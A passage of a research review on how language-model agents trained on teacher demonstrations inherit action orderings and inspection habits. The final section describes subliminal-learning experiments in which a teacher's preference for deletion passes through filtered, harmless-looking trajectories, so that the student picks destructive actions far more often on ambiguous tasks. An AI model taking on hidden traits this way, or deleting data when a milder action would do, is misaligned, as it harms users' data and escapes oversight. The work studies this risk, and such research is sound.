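| All steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
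| 70% of digits randomized | 62.0% |
| All digits randomized | 2.7% |

Shuffling every step eliminated the benefit of training, while training on solutions with wrong answers kept about two thirds of it. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a demonstration matters and the content of individual steps matters little. The last row shows a limit to this conclusion, because a student can learn from solutions with many wrong numbers but not from solutions in which every number is noise.

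The student trained on fully shuffled solutions also began more than 92% of its answers with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. Many steps opened with such words because the researchers had split the solutions at points of backtracking or checking. Shuffling moved these steps to the front, and the student learned to start with them. This is good evidence that a student can copy a demonstrated order even when the reason for it is missing.

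The student learned something useful from the intact solutions that it did not learn from the shuffled ones, which suggests that it learned some of the connections between steps. The experiment therefore doesn't show that students ignore reasons when the demonstrations contain them. It also provides little evidence about interchangeable calls, because many of the shuffled steps depended on earlier ones. Shuffling them was more like restarting the billing service before repairing the file than like swapping `chown` and `chmod`.

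### Shuffled trajectories in the prompt

A later experiment seems to contradict this. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, put ten earlier attempts at a task into a model's prompt and asked it to try again, without training it. When they shuffled the actions between the first and last in each attempt, the model did about as well as with intact attempts. Its average score in ScienceWorld was −38.6 with shuffled attempts and −42.2 with intact ones, a difference well within the variation between runs. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the scores were 0.243 and 0.245.

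Kwon and colleagues suggest that the model benefits from seeing the right actions, whatever their order. That is plausible, but their ScienceWorld comparison is weaker than it looks. Attempts at a different task gave a score of −43.0, almost the same as intact attempts at the right task. If the intact attempts were barely more useful than attempts at something else, shuffling them could not have removed much benefit. The comparison also lacks a score for the model with no attempts in its prompt, although a separate experiment found that earlier attempts did help. On MBPP, attempts at the right problem were clearly better, but each "trajectory" there is a single program, so the researchers shuffled lines of code rather than actions.

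The difference between training and prompting probably explains much of the conflict. Li and colleagues changed the student's weights to make scrambled sequences more likely, and the student then produced them. Kwon and colleagues prompted a model without changing its weights, so it kept everything it had already learned about sensible orders and could pick out useful actions and arrange them itself. Prompting can still cause copying. In another of their tests, showing the model ten programs raised the share of its answers that matched one of them from 16% to 34%. Telling the model to try something different hardly reduced the matching.

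The tasks also differ. ScienceWorld responds after every action, so an agent that takes an action too early can see that the action failed and try again. Someone writing out a maths solution gets no such feedback. A shuffled maths solution may also refer to a case it hasn't introduced yet, whereas "focus on potato" means the same thing wherever it appears.

The two experiments also use different measures. The maths tests count correct final answers. ScienceWorld gives partial credit for progress and can impose a penalty of 100 points for a disastrous action, so a few disasters can dominate the average. Neither experiment recorded whether the model's own steps followed the shuffled order. A model could score well in ScienceWorld by ignoring the shuffled order, or by copying it and recovering from the failures.

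To separate these explanations, researchers could train one copy of a model on a set of shuffled tool-use trajectories and put the same trajectories in another copy's prompt. They would then compare the order of the two copies' calls on the same tasks. If only the trained copy followed the shuffled order, training would be the cause.

### Changing what an inspection returns

A researcher can test whether a student has learned the reason for an order by changing what an inspection returns and seeing whether the student's next action changes. In the billing example, the researcher would stop a run just after `stat` and make two altered copies. In the first, the `stat` output shows that the file already has the right owner and lacks only its read permission. The second changes only an irrelevant detail, such as the file's timestamp. The researcher then has the student choose its next call many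 times from each copy.

A student that acts on the observation should skip `chown` and run `chmod` when the owner is already right, and should ignore the timestamp. A student that has learned only the sequence will run `chown` in both cases.

Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, provides a way to score such a test:

score = P(correct new action | decisive information changed) − P(action changes | irrelevant detail changed)

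If the student switches to `chmod` in 85% of runs when the owner is right, and changes its action in 5% of runs when only the timestamp differs, it scores 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80. A student that always runs `chown` scores zero, and so does one that chooses between the two calls at random, because it runs `chmod` equally often in both cases. The subtraction therefore keeps inconsistent behavior from being counted as a response to the evidence.

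In one of Jia's experiments, two models chose among six possible actions. Both always chose correctly when given the decisive information for the case, even without the rest of the context. When Jia replaced that information with information from a different case, they were right less than 2% of the time, and one of them followed the misplaced information in 96% of its answers. But the decisive information included a code for the correct action, so the models hardly had to interpret anything. An agent has to interpret more when it reads an owner's name in the output of `stat` and decides that `chown` is unnecessary. Jia also didn't compare students with their teachers, so the experiment doesn't show what students learn by imitation, though its design could be used to test that.

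Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, ran a more realistic version. They placed a complete solution to each task where the agent would find it, usually as a file called `solution.sh` in its working folder. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents saw the solution in 79–81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37–50%. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, the documentation described a command that returned the full solution. Agents saw this description in over 90% of runs but used the command in fewer than 7%.

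The agents' reasoning generally didn't mention the solution at all, which suggests they weren't avoiding it as a suspected trap. They were able to use it, since they did much better when the researchers put the solution in the user's request. Engländer and colleagues suggest that training on expert runs contributes to the problem. In those runs, tool results nearly always fit the expert's plan, so a student gets little practice at changing its plan.

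The training results give this some support. One model was trained on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader set of terminal tasks. In AppWorld, the AppWorld-trained model completed more tasks on a single attempt (44% against 35%) but used the solution command less often (3.7% of runs against 6.3%). It also used the solution less often on Terminal-Bench, but mainly because it found the solution file less often. Both models used the solution about 62–63% of the time once they had found the file. Three attempts to train agents to use such discoveries failed, including one that removed files partway through a run and later put them back.

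An agent that ignores an unexpected file may still respond to results it asked for. For example, it could ignore `solution.sh` but run `chown` only when `stat` shows the wrong owner. To test whether the agent has learned the reason for an order, the researcher therefore has to change the result that should decide the next call.

The researcher should also give the teacher the same test. If the teacher runs `chown` regardless of what `stat` shows, it isn't using the result, and a student that does the same has copied it accurately. The student should be tested as it was before training, too. If the student responded to the owner's name before training but not after, training has made it follow a fixed order instead of acting on what `stat` shows.

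The student also has to write new reasoning after the altered result. If the old reasoning still contains "First I'll fix the owner", the student may run `chown` because of that sentence. The altered result should also be one that the original model could handle. If the student runs `chown` on a symbolic link, it may be following a sequence, or it may not know that `chown` changes the linked file.

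## Do students take over the sequences their teachers use?

Students often take over their teachers' sequences. In the clearest case, a student began to edit and test in a single command after learning from a teacher that did so. But a student can also come to resemble its teacher because training made it more competent, and competent agents tend to work alike. To distinguish copying from general improvement, researchers need to compare the student with a model that had a different teacher, or with a model it never learned from.

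### Two teachers and three students

In *CyberForge*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) trained three of Google's open Gemma 4 models to repair security flaws in software. The students were E4B, the smallest, and two models with 12 and 31 billion parameters (12B and 31B). Each learned once from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and once from Gemma 4 31B, so the 31B student learned once from its own successful runs. All six combinations used the same training settings and the same harness for training and testing.

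In this harness, each agent turn is one shell command. Lbath and colleagues labelled the turns "explore", "edit" or "verify", where verifying means checking the work, for example by running a test. They gave commands that both edit and verify a separate label. Runs had different step limits, so the counts cover only the first 30 turns of each run.

### Checking after an edit

Before training, the 12B model made a median of 14 edit commands in runs with any edits, but it ran a check after an edit in only 20.7% of all runs. After training, it did so in 82.7%. Runs with such a check succeeded about as often as before, so the model's score improved because more runs included one.

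Part of the rise may come from learning to write valid commands. The original model produced badly formatted output on 38 of the 150 test tasks, compared with two or none for its trained versions. But even if none of those 38 runs reached a check, the rate among the other 112 would be only 28% (31 runs), so formatting can't explain most of the rise to 82.7%.

The task also nearly dictates that an agent checks after an edit, because a test can't confirm a repair the agent hasn't made yet. The measure also combines whether an agent checks with when it checks. An agent that never runs a test scores zero, and so does one that runs all its tests before its first edit. A precedence rate would show whether the order itself had changed.

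Both teachers nearly always checked their edits, GPT-5.4-mini in 98.7% of runs and Gemma 4 31B in 92.7%. No student learned from a teacher that skipped the check, so training on any competent agent's successful runs might have produced the same rise.

### Editing and testing in one command

The teachers differed in how often they edited and tested in one command. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 51% of its turns, while the original Gemma models did so in 7% to 11% of theirs. After learning from GPT-5.4-mini, the 12B model's share rose from 7% to 55% and the 31B model's from 9% to 22%. The share did not rise for students of the same sizes that learned from Gemma 4 31B.

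The Gemma-taught students make the evidence strong because they started from the same weights as the GPT-taught students, trained with the same settings and worked in the same harness. If the harness or training on successful repairs in general encouraged combined commands, the Gemma-taught students should have changed too. Gemma 4 31B used combined commands in only about 9% of turns, so a student that copied it would have used them about as often as before training.

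The two sets of demonstrations differed in size, with 1,194 from GPT-5.4-mini and 880 from Gemma 4 31B, and in tasks, because each teacher contributed only its successes. Yang and colleagues, who compared four teachers for terminal agents, avoided a mismatch in tasks by using only those that all four had solved. These differences seem unlikely to explain a shift from 7% to 55%, though. Lbath and colleagues also list only one random seed, so the shift might be larger or smaller if they repeated the training. The gap between the student's 55% and the teacher's 51% is too small to interpret with confidence.

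The 31B model copied much less of the habit, closing 13 of the 42 percentage points between its original rate and its teacher's. It already checked its edits in 92.7% of runs before training, so it may have had an established way of working that was harder to change, but the experiment doesn't test this. It still repaired 72.7% of the test tasks, close to its teacher's 74.0%, even though it used combined commands less than half as often.

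When an agent combines two steps in one command, the label doesn't record which came first, although testing a change makes sense only after making it. But combining steps does affect what the agent knows when it acts. If an agent in the billing example puts `chown` and the restart into one command, it sees the output of both only after the command finishes, so an unexpected result from `chown` can't change its decision to restart unless it wrote the command to stop on an error.

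This pattern is optional, since one command or two can leave the files in the same state. GPT-5.4-mini used it often, so the students had many chances to see it. The experiment therefore supports the claim that students copy visible sequences, but it is not evidence that they can pick up a preference from demonstrations that never show it.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its student

Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, looked for inherited habits in existing agents. The study compared published runs from ten agents on SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix real bugs in open-source projects. The student was SWE-agent-LM-32B, which Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) made in *SWE-smith* by training Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B on 5,016 successful runs by the teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both student and teacher worked in SWE-agent, a harness for repairing code.

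Oderinwale reduced each run to a list of actions, such as reading a file, editing or running a test, and merged actions that often occurred together into longer units. An agent's distribution is then the share of its behaviour that each unit makes up. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two such distributions, p and q, are:

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

The entropy H measures in bits how unpredictable a distribution is: H(p) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), summed over all units v. The divergence is the entropy of the averaged distribution minus the average of the two entropies. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no units in common.

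Suppose one agent runs `chown` before `chmod` in 80% of repairs and another in 20%. Their averaged distribution is an even split, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each agent's own entropy is 0.72 bits, so the divergence is 0.28 bits. If the second agent ran `chown` first in 60% of repairs, the divergence would be about 0.03 bits.

These figures treat each ordered pair of commands as a unit. With single commands as units, the divergence would be zero, because both agents run each command once per repair. Oderinwale's merged units keep some information about order, but the divergence also rises if one agent edits more or tests less than the other.

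The divergence between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its student was 0.250, the lowest for any pair of agents. It was 0.518 between models of the same family but different generations, and 0.533 for one model in two harnesses. The teacher and student were much more alike than the other pairs, but far from identical. With only two options, for example, a divergence of 0.25 would arise if one agent chose the first option about 79% of the time and the other about 21%. A divergence of 0.518 would arise if those shares were about 90% and 10%.

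Oderinwale also identified the pair of successive actions that most distinguished each agent. For both the teacher and the student, it was creating a file and then running a test. The teacher did this at 9.7 times the baseline rate and the student at 6.0 times. The pair made up 2.9% of the teacher's transitions between actions, or about one per run, and 2.3% of the student's. The agents might be writing a short script to reproduce a bug and then running it.

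Shared transitions are more direct evidence about order than the overall divergence, but on their own they are weak evidence of inheritance because unrelated agents share distinctive transitions too. The most distinctive transition for both Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 was creating a file and then editing. For both Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, it was running a test and then editing. Oderinwale does not identify either pair of models as teacher and student.

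### Recognizing an agent by its actions

Students can inherit a recognizable style only if their teachers have one. Oderinwale trained a classifier to identify which agent had produced an unseen trajectory, and it was right 85.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% for random guessing. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on tasks that were not in its training data, so the classifier was recognizing the agents and not just the tasks.

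Some of this accuracy comes from the harness. The classifier identified agents almost perfectly when they ran in Agentless or Moatless, two harnesses that impose much of the procedure, but it often confused GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus, which both ran in SWE-agent. This result shows that agents have consistent habits, but not where those habits came from.

SWE-agent-LM-32B probably took over some habits from its teacher, Claude, and kept or acquired others that made it distinctive. A classifier should often mistake a close copy for the original, but SWE-agent-LM-32B was one of the two easiest agents to identify.

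### Other explanations for the resemblance

Ten agents form 45 pairs, only one of which is a teacher and its student. If every pair were equally likely to be the closest, this pair would be the closest by chance about 2% of the time. But some pairs had more in common from the start. The shared harness alone does not explain the resemblance, since the generations of Claude and GPT also ran in SWE-agent and were about twice as far apart as the teacher and student. Timing is harder to rule out, because Oderinwale found that models from similar release periods behave alike, and the student came out about two months after its teacher.

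A more serious gap is that the ten agents do not include Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B before its training on Claude's runs, so the comparison can't show how much closer to Claude the training brought the model. Training also raised the model's success rate from 6.8% to 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the test with 500 tasks. Any move closer to Claude might have happened partly because the model got better at fixing bugs.

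The teacher and student also seem to have worked on different tasks. Oderinwale used 284 runs by the teacher and 499 by the student. The teacher succeeded in 50.7% of its runs, which is 144 repairs. That equals 48.0% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, exactly the rate Yang and colleagues give for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on that benchmark. So the teacher's runs probably come from Lite and the student's from Verified. Different tasks would usually make two agents look less alike, so this mismatch probably doesn't explain the low divergence.

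Oderinwale suggests that copying the teacher's procedure could help the student succeed, but the evidence for this is very weak. The student's successful runs shared 20.4% of the teacher's tool signatures, and its failed runs shared 19.3%. Oderinwale gives no estimate of uncertainty for this difference of about one percentage point. Even a reliable difference wouldn't show that copying helps, because easy tasks could lead to both routine behaviour and success.

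The student's actions were also less varied than the teacher's, by 0.41 bits of entropy. Training may have caused this, but Yang and colleagues ran the student with greedy decoding, which also reduces variety. If the published runs used that setting, the lower entropy doesn't show what the student learned.

### A comparison before and after training

In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 200 customer-service runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before and after training, they measured the student's similarity to Claude and to DeepSeek R1, which had supplied no demonstrations.

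Their sequencing score combines how often an agent reads just before a change, how often it reads just after one, and how often it retries a tool after an error. A second score compares how agents reuse the results of earlier calls. They also used a general measure, graph edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one run's graph of tool calls into another's. The table gives it as a similarity, so higher values mean the runs are more alike.

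| Measure | Similarity to Claude, before and after | Similarity to DeepSeek R1, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sequencing | 0.50 → 0.58 | 0.63 → 0.49 |
| Reuse of results | 0.73 → 0.99 | 0.71 → 0.87 |
| Graph edit distance | 0.42 → 0.65 | 0.39 → 0.59 |

Measured by graph edit distance, the student moved almost as far towards DeepSeek R1 as towards Claude. Without DeepSeek R1 as a comparison, the whole 0.23 rise in similarity to Claude could have been mistaken for copying. Oderinwale's comparison carries the same risk, since the student might resemble Claude because it had become more competent.

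Measured by the sequencing score, the student ordered its tool calls more like DeepSeek R1 before training and more like Claude, its teacher, afterwards. This is consistent with copying, but the student's similarity to Claude rose by only 0.08, and the experiment had one student and one comparison model.

The score uses cosine similarity, which compares the proportions among the three rates, not their size. An agent that reads before and after 20% of its changes therefore counts as identical to one that does so for 80%, if neither retries after errors. The result supports some transfer of sequencing, but it can't show how much more or less often the student inspected before acting.

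### Call counts and the mix of tools

Some studies show that students inherit other features of their teachers' behaviour, but these studies don't measure order. *MAGA* (2026) describes an agent for phones, desktops and websites that learned from a specialist teacher for each. In 900 single-step tests, its action matched the relevant teacher's 61.5% of the time, and another teacher's but not the relevant one's 14.8% of the time. Some of these matches must be correct actions that any good agent would choose. Because each test covered one step, the agent could match its teacher often and still order the steps of a longer task differently.

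In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared two teachers on the same 30,000 professional tasks. They trained one copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on runs by GLM-5.3 and another on runs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, with the same training settings. They then tested both students on 220 other tasks.

| Teacher | Teacher's tool calls per training task | Student's tool calls per test task |
|---|---|---|
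| GLM-5.3 | 65.8 | 110.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 44.9 | 66.0 |

The student of the teacher that made more tool calls also made more calls itself. Both teachers wrote about 48,000 tokens of reasoning per task, so GLM-5.3 didn't make more calls simply because it was wordier. The students' mix of tools also resembled that of their teachers. The harness may explain some of the difference, because DeepSeek's demonstrations all came from one harness, while about a sixth of the full GLM-5.3 collection came from another.

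The number of calls and the mix of tools don't show whether the students learned the order of calls from their teachers. Two agents could each make 40 edits and run 20 tests, with one testing after every second edit and the other leaving all its tests to the end. Zeng and colleagues could test for this in their existing runs by choosing two calls that a task allows in either order and comparing how often one comes before the other for both teachers, both students and the original model.

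## What do students learn when teachers inspect before they act?

Students seem to solve more tasks when their teachers inspect files and folders before changing them. They probably learn to make inspection calls themselves, since much of the benefit disappears when training leaves the teachers' inspection calls out of the loss. But the main study scored students on finished tasks and did not report how often they inspected files or folders, so its evidence about the order of students' own calls is indirect.

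### Four teachers on the same tasks

In that study, Yang and colleagues compared four teachers for terminal agents. They built a task collection, Terminal-Lego, from questions on StackOverflow, a website where programmers ask for technical help. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each question into an instruction, a set of files, a reference solution and tests. The researchers ran each solution in a container and kept the task only if the tests passed, which left 15,389 of 36,846 candidates.

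The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on each teacher's 8,100 successful runs, which covered the same tasks in the same harness, Terminus-2. They then tested the students three times on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Turns per demonstration | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
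| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Before training, the students scored 2.5% and 3.4%. Every teacher improved their scores, but the strongest students came from the teacher that was worst at solving problems itself, and the weakest came from the best. Other tables in the paper list Claude's score as 62.9% and its 32B student's as 15.4%, but using those figures doesn't change the ranking of the teachers or the students.

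Yang and colleagues give no margins of error. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, report standard errors of 1.3 to 1.7 points for 32B students on the same benchmark, also with three runs per task. If the errors here are similar, the difference between two students has a standard error of about two points. The 5.1-point gap between Claude's student and DeepSeek's is therefore probably real, but the 1.1-point gap between GLM-5's and DeepSeek's could easily be chance. Retraining the students could add further variation.

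Raoof and colleagues found a similar reversal. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of their five teachers on the benchmarks, but its 8B student scored 3.75% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, while the student of the older GLM-4.7 scored 8.6%.

Inspection can't explain every case in which a lower-scoring model is the better teacher. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that QwQ-32B taught maths and coding better than DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on average. Those demonstrations were written reasoning, with no files to inspect. The effect of demonstrations also depends on the student. In *Tmax* (2026), a training mixture that included data from DeepSeek-V3.2 improved Qwen3 8B but made the newer Qwen3.5 9B worse.

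### The targeted observation ratio

Yang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.2 taught best because its runs showed more inspection. To measure this, they define the targeted observation ratio, which is the share of state-changing commands that come after an inspection of a related path:

ratio = state-changing commands with an earlier inspection of a related path / all state-changing commands

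An inspection counts if it targets the same file as the action that follows, the folder containing that file, or something else directly related to it. For example, reading a script before running it counts, but listing an unrelated folder does not.

Suppose an agent repairing the billing service runs six commands:

1. `ls /etc/billing`
2. `chown billing /etc/billing/app.conf`
3. `chmod u+r /etc/billing/app.conf`
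4. `mkdir /var/log/billing`
5. `rm /tmp/billing.lock`
6. `stat /etc/billing/app.conf`

The four commands in the middle change something. `chown` and `chmod` count as supported because the agent had already listed the folder that holds the file. `mkdir` and `rm` do not, because the agent had not looked in `/var/log` or `/tmp`. The `stat` at the end runs after all four changes, so it supports none of them. The ratio is 2/4, or 50%. If the agent had run the same six commands with `ls` last, the ratio would have been zero, so the ratio depends on the order of the commands as well as the amount of inspection.

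In this example, the ratio counts `chown` as supported, although the output of `ls` gave the agent no reason to run it. A plain `ls` prints the names of files but not their owners. The ratio would also count `rm` as unsupported even if an error message had named the lock file as the problem. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio does not establish whether an inspection was necessary for the action that followed, or sufficient to justify it.

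The ratio was 2.5% for Claude, 6.5% for Qwen3.5-Plus, 7.3% for GLM-5 and 13.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Ranking the teachers by this ratio gives the same order as ranking them by their 32B students' scores, but with only four teachers, this is suggestive at best.

Even DeepSeek's ratio is surprisingly low, given that 95.8% of its runs began with a turn that included an inspection. If listing a task's main folder counted as support for every later change inside it, the ratio would probably be much higher. The researchers' matching rule may therefore be narrower than their definition suggests, and comparisons between ratios are more useful than the values themselves.

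DeepSeek-V3.2 also did much of its inspecting after making changes. Among turns that contained both kinds of command, 48.0% had inspections only after a change, 30.1% only before one, and 15.0% both before and after. An agent that reads back a file it has just written is checking its work, but this raises the ratio only if the agent then changes something related. DeepSeek's students may have benefited from these checks as well as from inspections before a change.

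### Longer runs and visible mistakes

DeepSeek's demonstrations were also the longest, so its students might have learned more just because they saw more steps or saw the teacher recover from mistakes. To test this, Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 attempt 1,100 hard tasks five times each, then compared the shortest and longest successful runs on each task. The long runs averaged 12.2 turns and the short ones 8.9. The long runs also contained more errors, but the 32B student trained on them scored 12.7%, slightly below the 13.9% of the student trained on the short ones.

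The researchers also trained students on 1,700 tasks for which no teacher's run showed an error message. DeepSeek's 32B student still did best, with 19.1%, followed by those of GLM-5 (15.4%), Qwen3.5-Plus (11.2%) and Claude (10.5%). DeepSeek's student scored only 1.5 points lower than when trained on the full set. Yang and colleagues write that all the others lost more than five points, but in their tables only Qwen3.5-Plus's student did. Claude's lost 5.0 and GLM-5's lost 4.1.

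This is good evidence that recovery from visible errors is not the main reason for DeepSeek's advantage. Length is harder to rule out. A comparison of nine turns with 12 is weak evidence about the difference between four and seven, and even among error-free runs, Claude's averaged 2.9 turns and DeepSeek's averaged 5.4. Raoof and colleagues trained better students when they dropped runs of fewer than five turns than when they used either of two other filters, and the gain persisted when they matched the amount of training text. That filter would remove many of Claude's runs. A run of three turns may contain too few decisions to teach much, whether or not any of them are inspections.

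Claude may also have needed to inspect the files less because it had written the tasks. If it usually guessed their contents correctly, its runs would solve the tasks well but be poor demonstrations for a student that can't make the same guesses.

### High-ratio runs and failed runs

Demonstrations from different teachers differ in many ways, including wording, so Yang and colleagues also compared successful DeepSeek runs with each other. They used the five attempts at each hard task to make three sets of 1,100 runs on the same tasks.

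| Runs selected | Ratio | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| High ratio | 14.3% | 7.5% | 14.6% |
| Random | 13.5% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| Low ratio | 11.1% | 5.6% | 11.8% |

The results are in the same direction for both students, but the evidence is weak. For the 32B student, the gap between high and low is 2.8 points, or between two and three tasks out of 89, which is not much more than the likely standard error. The two sets also differ very little in the ratio, by about one supported change in every 31. If the gap is real, the high-ratio runs were probably more careful in other ways too.

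Next, the researchers trained students on 2,500 runs in which DeepSeek-V3.2 failed the task. The 32B student scored 16.1%, about the same as the one trained on 8,100 of Claude's successful runs. The 8B student scored only 3.5%, one point above its score before training. Yang and colleagues conclude that students can learn a useful procedure from a failed run. This is plausible, but a failed run can still contain many correct edits, so the 32B student may have learned more than how to inspect.

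Training on failed runs can also make a student worse. In *CLI-Universe* (2026), Qwen3-32B scored 33.4% on the same benchmark after training on 6,000 successful runs, but 28.2% after training on an unfiltered set of 10,000 runs, including failures. A careful teacher's failed runs may be better training data than a hasty teacher's successful runs, but still worse than the careful teacher's successful ones.

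### Removing the loss on inspection turns

The most informative test separates learning to inspect from seeing what an inspection returns. Yang and colleagues took DeepSeek's 8,100 successful runs and removed the loss from every turn that contained only inspection commands. Those turns and their results stayed in the trajectory, so the student could still use them to predict later turns.

Suppose the teacher runs `stat` in one turn and `chown` in the next. The ordinary loss trains the student to produce both commands. Masking the inspection turn removes the direct training in producing `stat`, but the student still sees `stat` and its output, and still learns to run `chown` after them. Seeing the results is not all that matters, since masking lowered the 32B student's score from 20.6% to 13.8% and the 8B student's from 10.5% to 3.8%.

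Deleting the inspection turns would have been a worse test. The student would have seen `chown` without the evidence that led to it, and a lower score could have come from learning to act without evidence. Masking keeps the evidence in place. The masked student learns what to do after an inspection, but when it works alone, nobody inspects for it. If it doesn't run `stat` itself, it has to choose its next command from a history unlike the ones in its training.

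This mask covers the teacher's requests for output, unlike the usual mask on the output itself that Zhang and colleagues studied.

The drop is large compared with the likely error, but the mask also removed a lot of other training. It cut the average number of turns that counted toward the training loss from 7.3 to 4.4 per run. In Terminus-2, each turn also contains an analysis and a plan, so the student lost practice at diagnosing problems as well as at writing `ls` and `cat`. The study doesn't include a comparison that masks the same number of state-changing turns, which would help show how much of the drop comes from losing inspections in particular.

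The number of masked turns is also odd. In the full collection of 15,389 runs, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced 22,245 turns with only inspection commands, or about 1.4 per run, yet the researchers masked 2.9 per run. The successful runs may have contained more of these turns, or the researchers may have classified commands differently in the two analyses. `cat` can read or write a file, and about half of DeepSeek's uses wrote one. If the masking treated those writes as inspections, it also removed the loss from turns that created files, which would make the drop much less informative.

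In a smaller test, the researchers controlled for the number of masked turns by masking half of the targeted inspections (those related to a later change), an equal number of untargeted ones, or an equal number chosen at random. In each case, masking removed the training signal from about 0.8 turns per run.

| Inspection turns masked | 32B student |
|---|---|
| None | 20.6% |
| Untargeted | 19.7% |
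| Random | 19.1% |
| Targeted | 17.2% |

The text gives 17.6% for the last row instead of 17.2%. With either figure, masking inspections related to a later change hurt performance more than masking the same number of other inspections, as we would expect if students learn to inspect what they are about to change. However, the difference is only 2.1 or 2.5 points, about the size of the likely standard error.

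### Telling the teacher to inspect first

Yang and colleagues also tried to make Claude a better teacher by adding two instructions to its prompt. Claude was to start by inspecting the environment and the relevant files as thoroughly as possible, and it was not to write, create or modify anything until it had fully checked the current file contents and folder structure. Claude then repeated the 8,100 tasks.

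Claude's ratio rose from 2.5% to 6.6%, and its 32B student's score rose from 15.4% to 19.5%. The instructions also helped Claude solve more of the roughly 15,000 Terminal-Lego tasks, 95.4% with them compared with 88.7% without.

This is the best evidence that how a teacher works affects its students, because the model and the tasks stayed the same. It does not show that the order of inspection and change was responsible, because instructions to be thorough could also produce longer runs and fuller explanations. The ratio also does not reliably predict the size of the effect. Qwen3.5-Plus had almost the same ratio as the prompted Claude, but its student scored 17.2%.

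Instructing the teacher does not always help. In *AutoMaster* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent wrote instructions for a fixed teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview, and chose which of the teacher's runs to use for training. The instructions covered many habits, such as checking a claim against independent evidence. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a four-billion-parameter student scored 28.1% after training on these runs, compared with 22.5% after training on ordinary successful runs. A nine-billion-parameter student scored 35.6%, compared with 26.6%. But when the agent wrote instructions without choosing the runs, the smaller student scored 20.2%, slightly worse than with ordinary runs.

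Chen and colleagues also tested whether to leave the teacher's instructions in the student's training prompt. Leaving them in raised scores by 2.2 to 4.0 points across three kinds of task and two sizes of student, even though the students did not have the instructions when tested. In one demonstration, the teacher used an instruction to work out that a script didn't need `chmod` because it would run through an interpreter. The researchers suggest that keeping such an instruction helps the student learn when an action applies. Keeping instructions to inspect first could help in the same way, as they at least make clear that the checks should inform the changes.

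### Do the students themselves inspect first?

Yang and colleagues do not report the targeted observation ratio for their students. The students probably did inspect more, since training on inspection turns improved their scores, but they could also have scored higher because they checked their work after a change or wrote better commands. Calculating the ratio for the students' test runs would show whether they inspected before changing things, and whether masking made them do so less often.

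The training loss is also inconclusive. The 32B student's final loss was 0.183 on DeepSeek's runs and between 0.063 and 0.070 on the other teachers'. Yang and colleagues interpret the higher loss as a sign that DeepSeek's habit of inspecting was new to the student and therefore hard to imitate. But DeepSeek's runs may have been harder to predict for other reasons, such as more varied wording.

Even if the students did inspect first, they would have been copying an order shown in thousands of runs, so the study provides no evidence about preferences that demonstrations never show.

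Lbath and colleagues measured how often their students checked an edit, and *SWE-Trail* (2026) reports how often students reread files while fixing software issues. In *SWE-Trail*, students that learned from runs collected with its history-guided method took fewer actions and repeated fewer reads than the comparison students on two benchmarks. Their demonstrations also contained fewer actions and repeated reads than those given to the comparison students. These students also resolved more issues, although the experiment does not establish that reading less was the cause.

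More inspection is therefore not always better. Rereading a file gives an agent no new information if the file hasn't changed and its contents are still in the prompt. But *SWE-Trail* also counts a read as repeated when it follows an edit, so some of the reads its students dropped may have been useful checks.

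## Can a student delete first or change permissions first without having seen it done?

Learning from demonstrations that contain no deletions can probably make a student more likely to delete things. In the main experiment, 35.5% of the student's first choices were destructive, compared with 1.2% for the original model, although the format of the demonstrations caused part of this rise. The evidence for changing permissions first is weaker because it comes from only 20 tasks, and several pairs of models showed little or no effect.

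### From owls to agents

In subliminal learning, a student picks up a trait of its teacher from data that seem unrelated to it. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard example, in which a teacher instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls too.

Dang and colleagues tested whether a preference for an action can pass to an agent in the same way. They chose a preference for deleting something when a milder response would do, and a preference for running `chmod` before any other permission-related command.

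The deletion experiment has five steps. The numbers below come from the first version of the paper.

1. The researchers train a teacher on 150 tasks that call for deletion, such as "Purge expired database records". They aim for a teacher that deletes on 80–100% of new tasks of this kind.
2. The teacher then does 400 safe tasks, such as reading files and looking up users. It has tools for searching, listing and reading, but none for deleting.
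3. A filter discards every trajectory that contains a word such as "delete", "remove", "rm", "purge" or "terminate". This removes about 15% of them, which would leave roughly 340.
4. The researchers train a student on the remaining trajectories.
5. They give the student ambiguous tasks, such as "Dealing with a suspicious file", with both destructive and neutral tools available. The instructions never tell it to delete anything.

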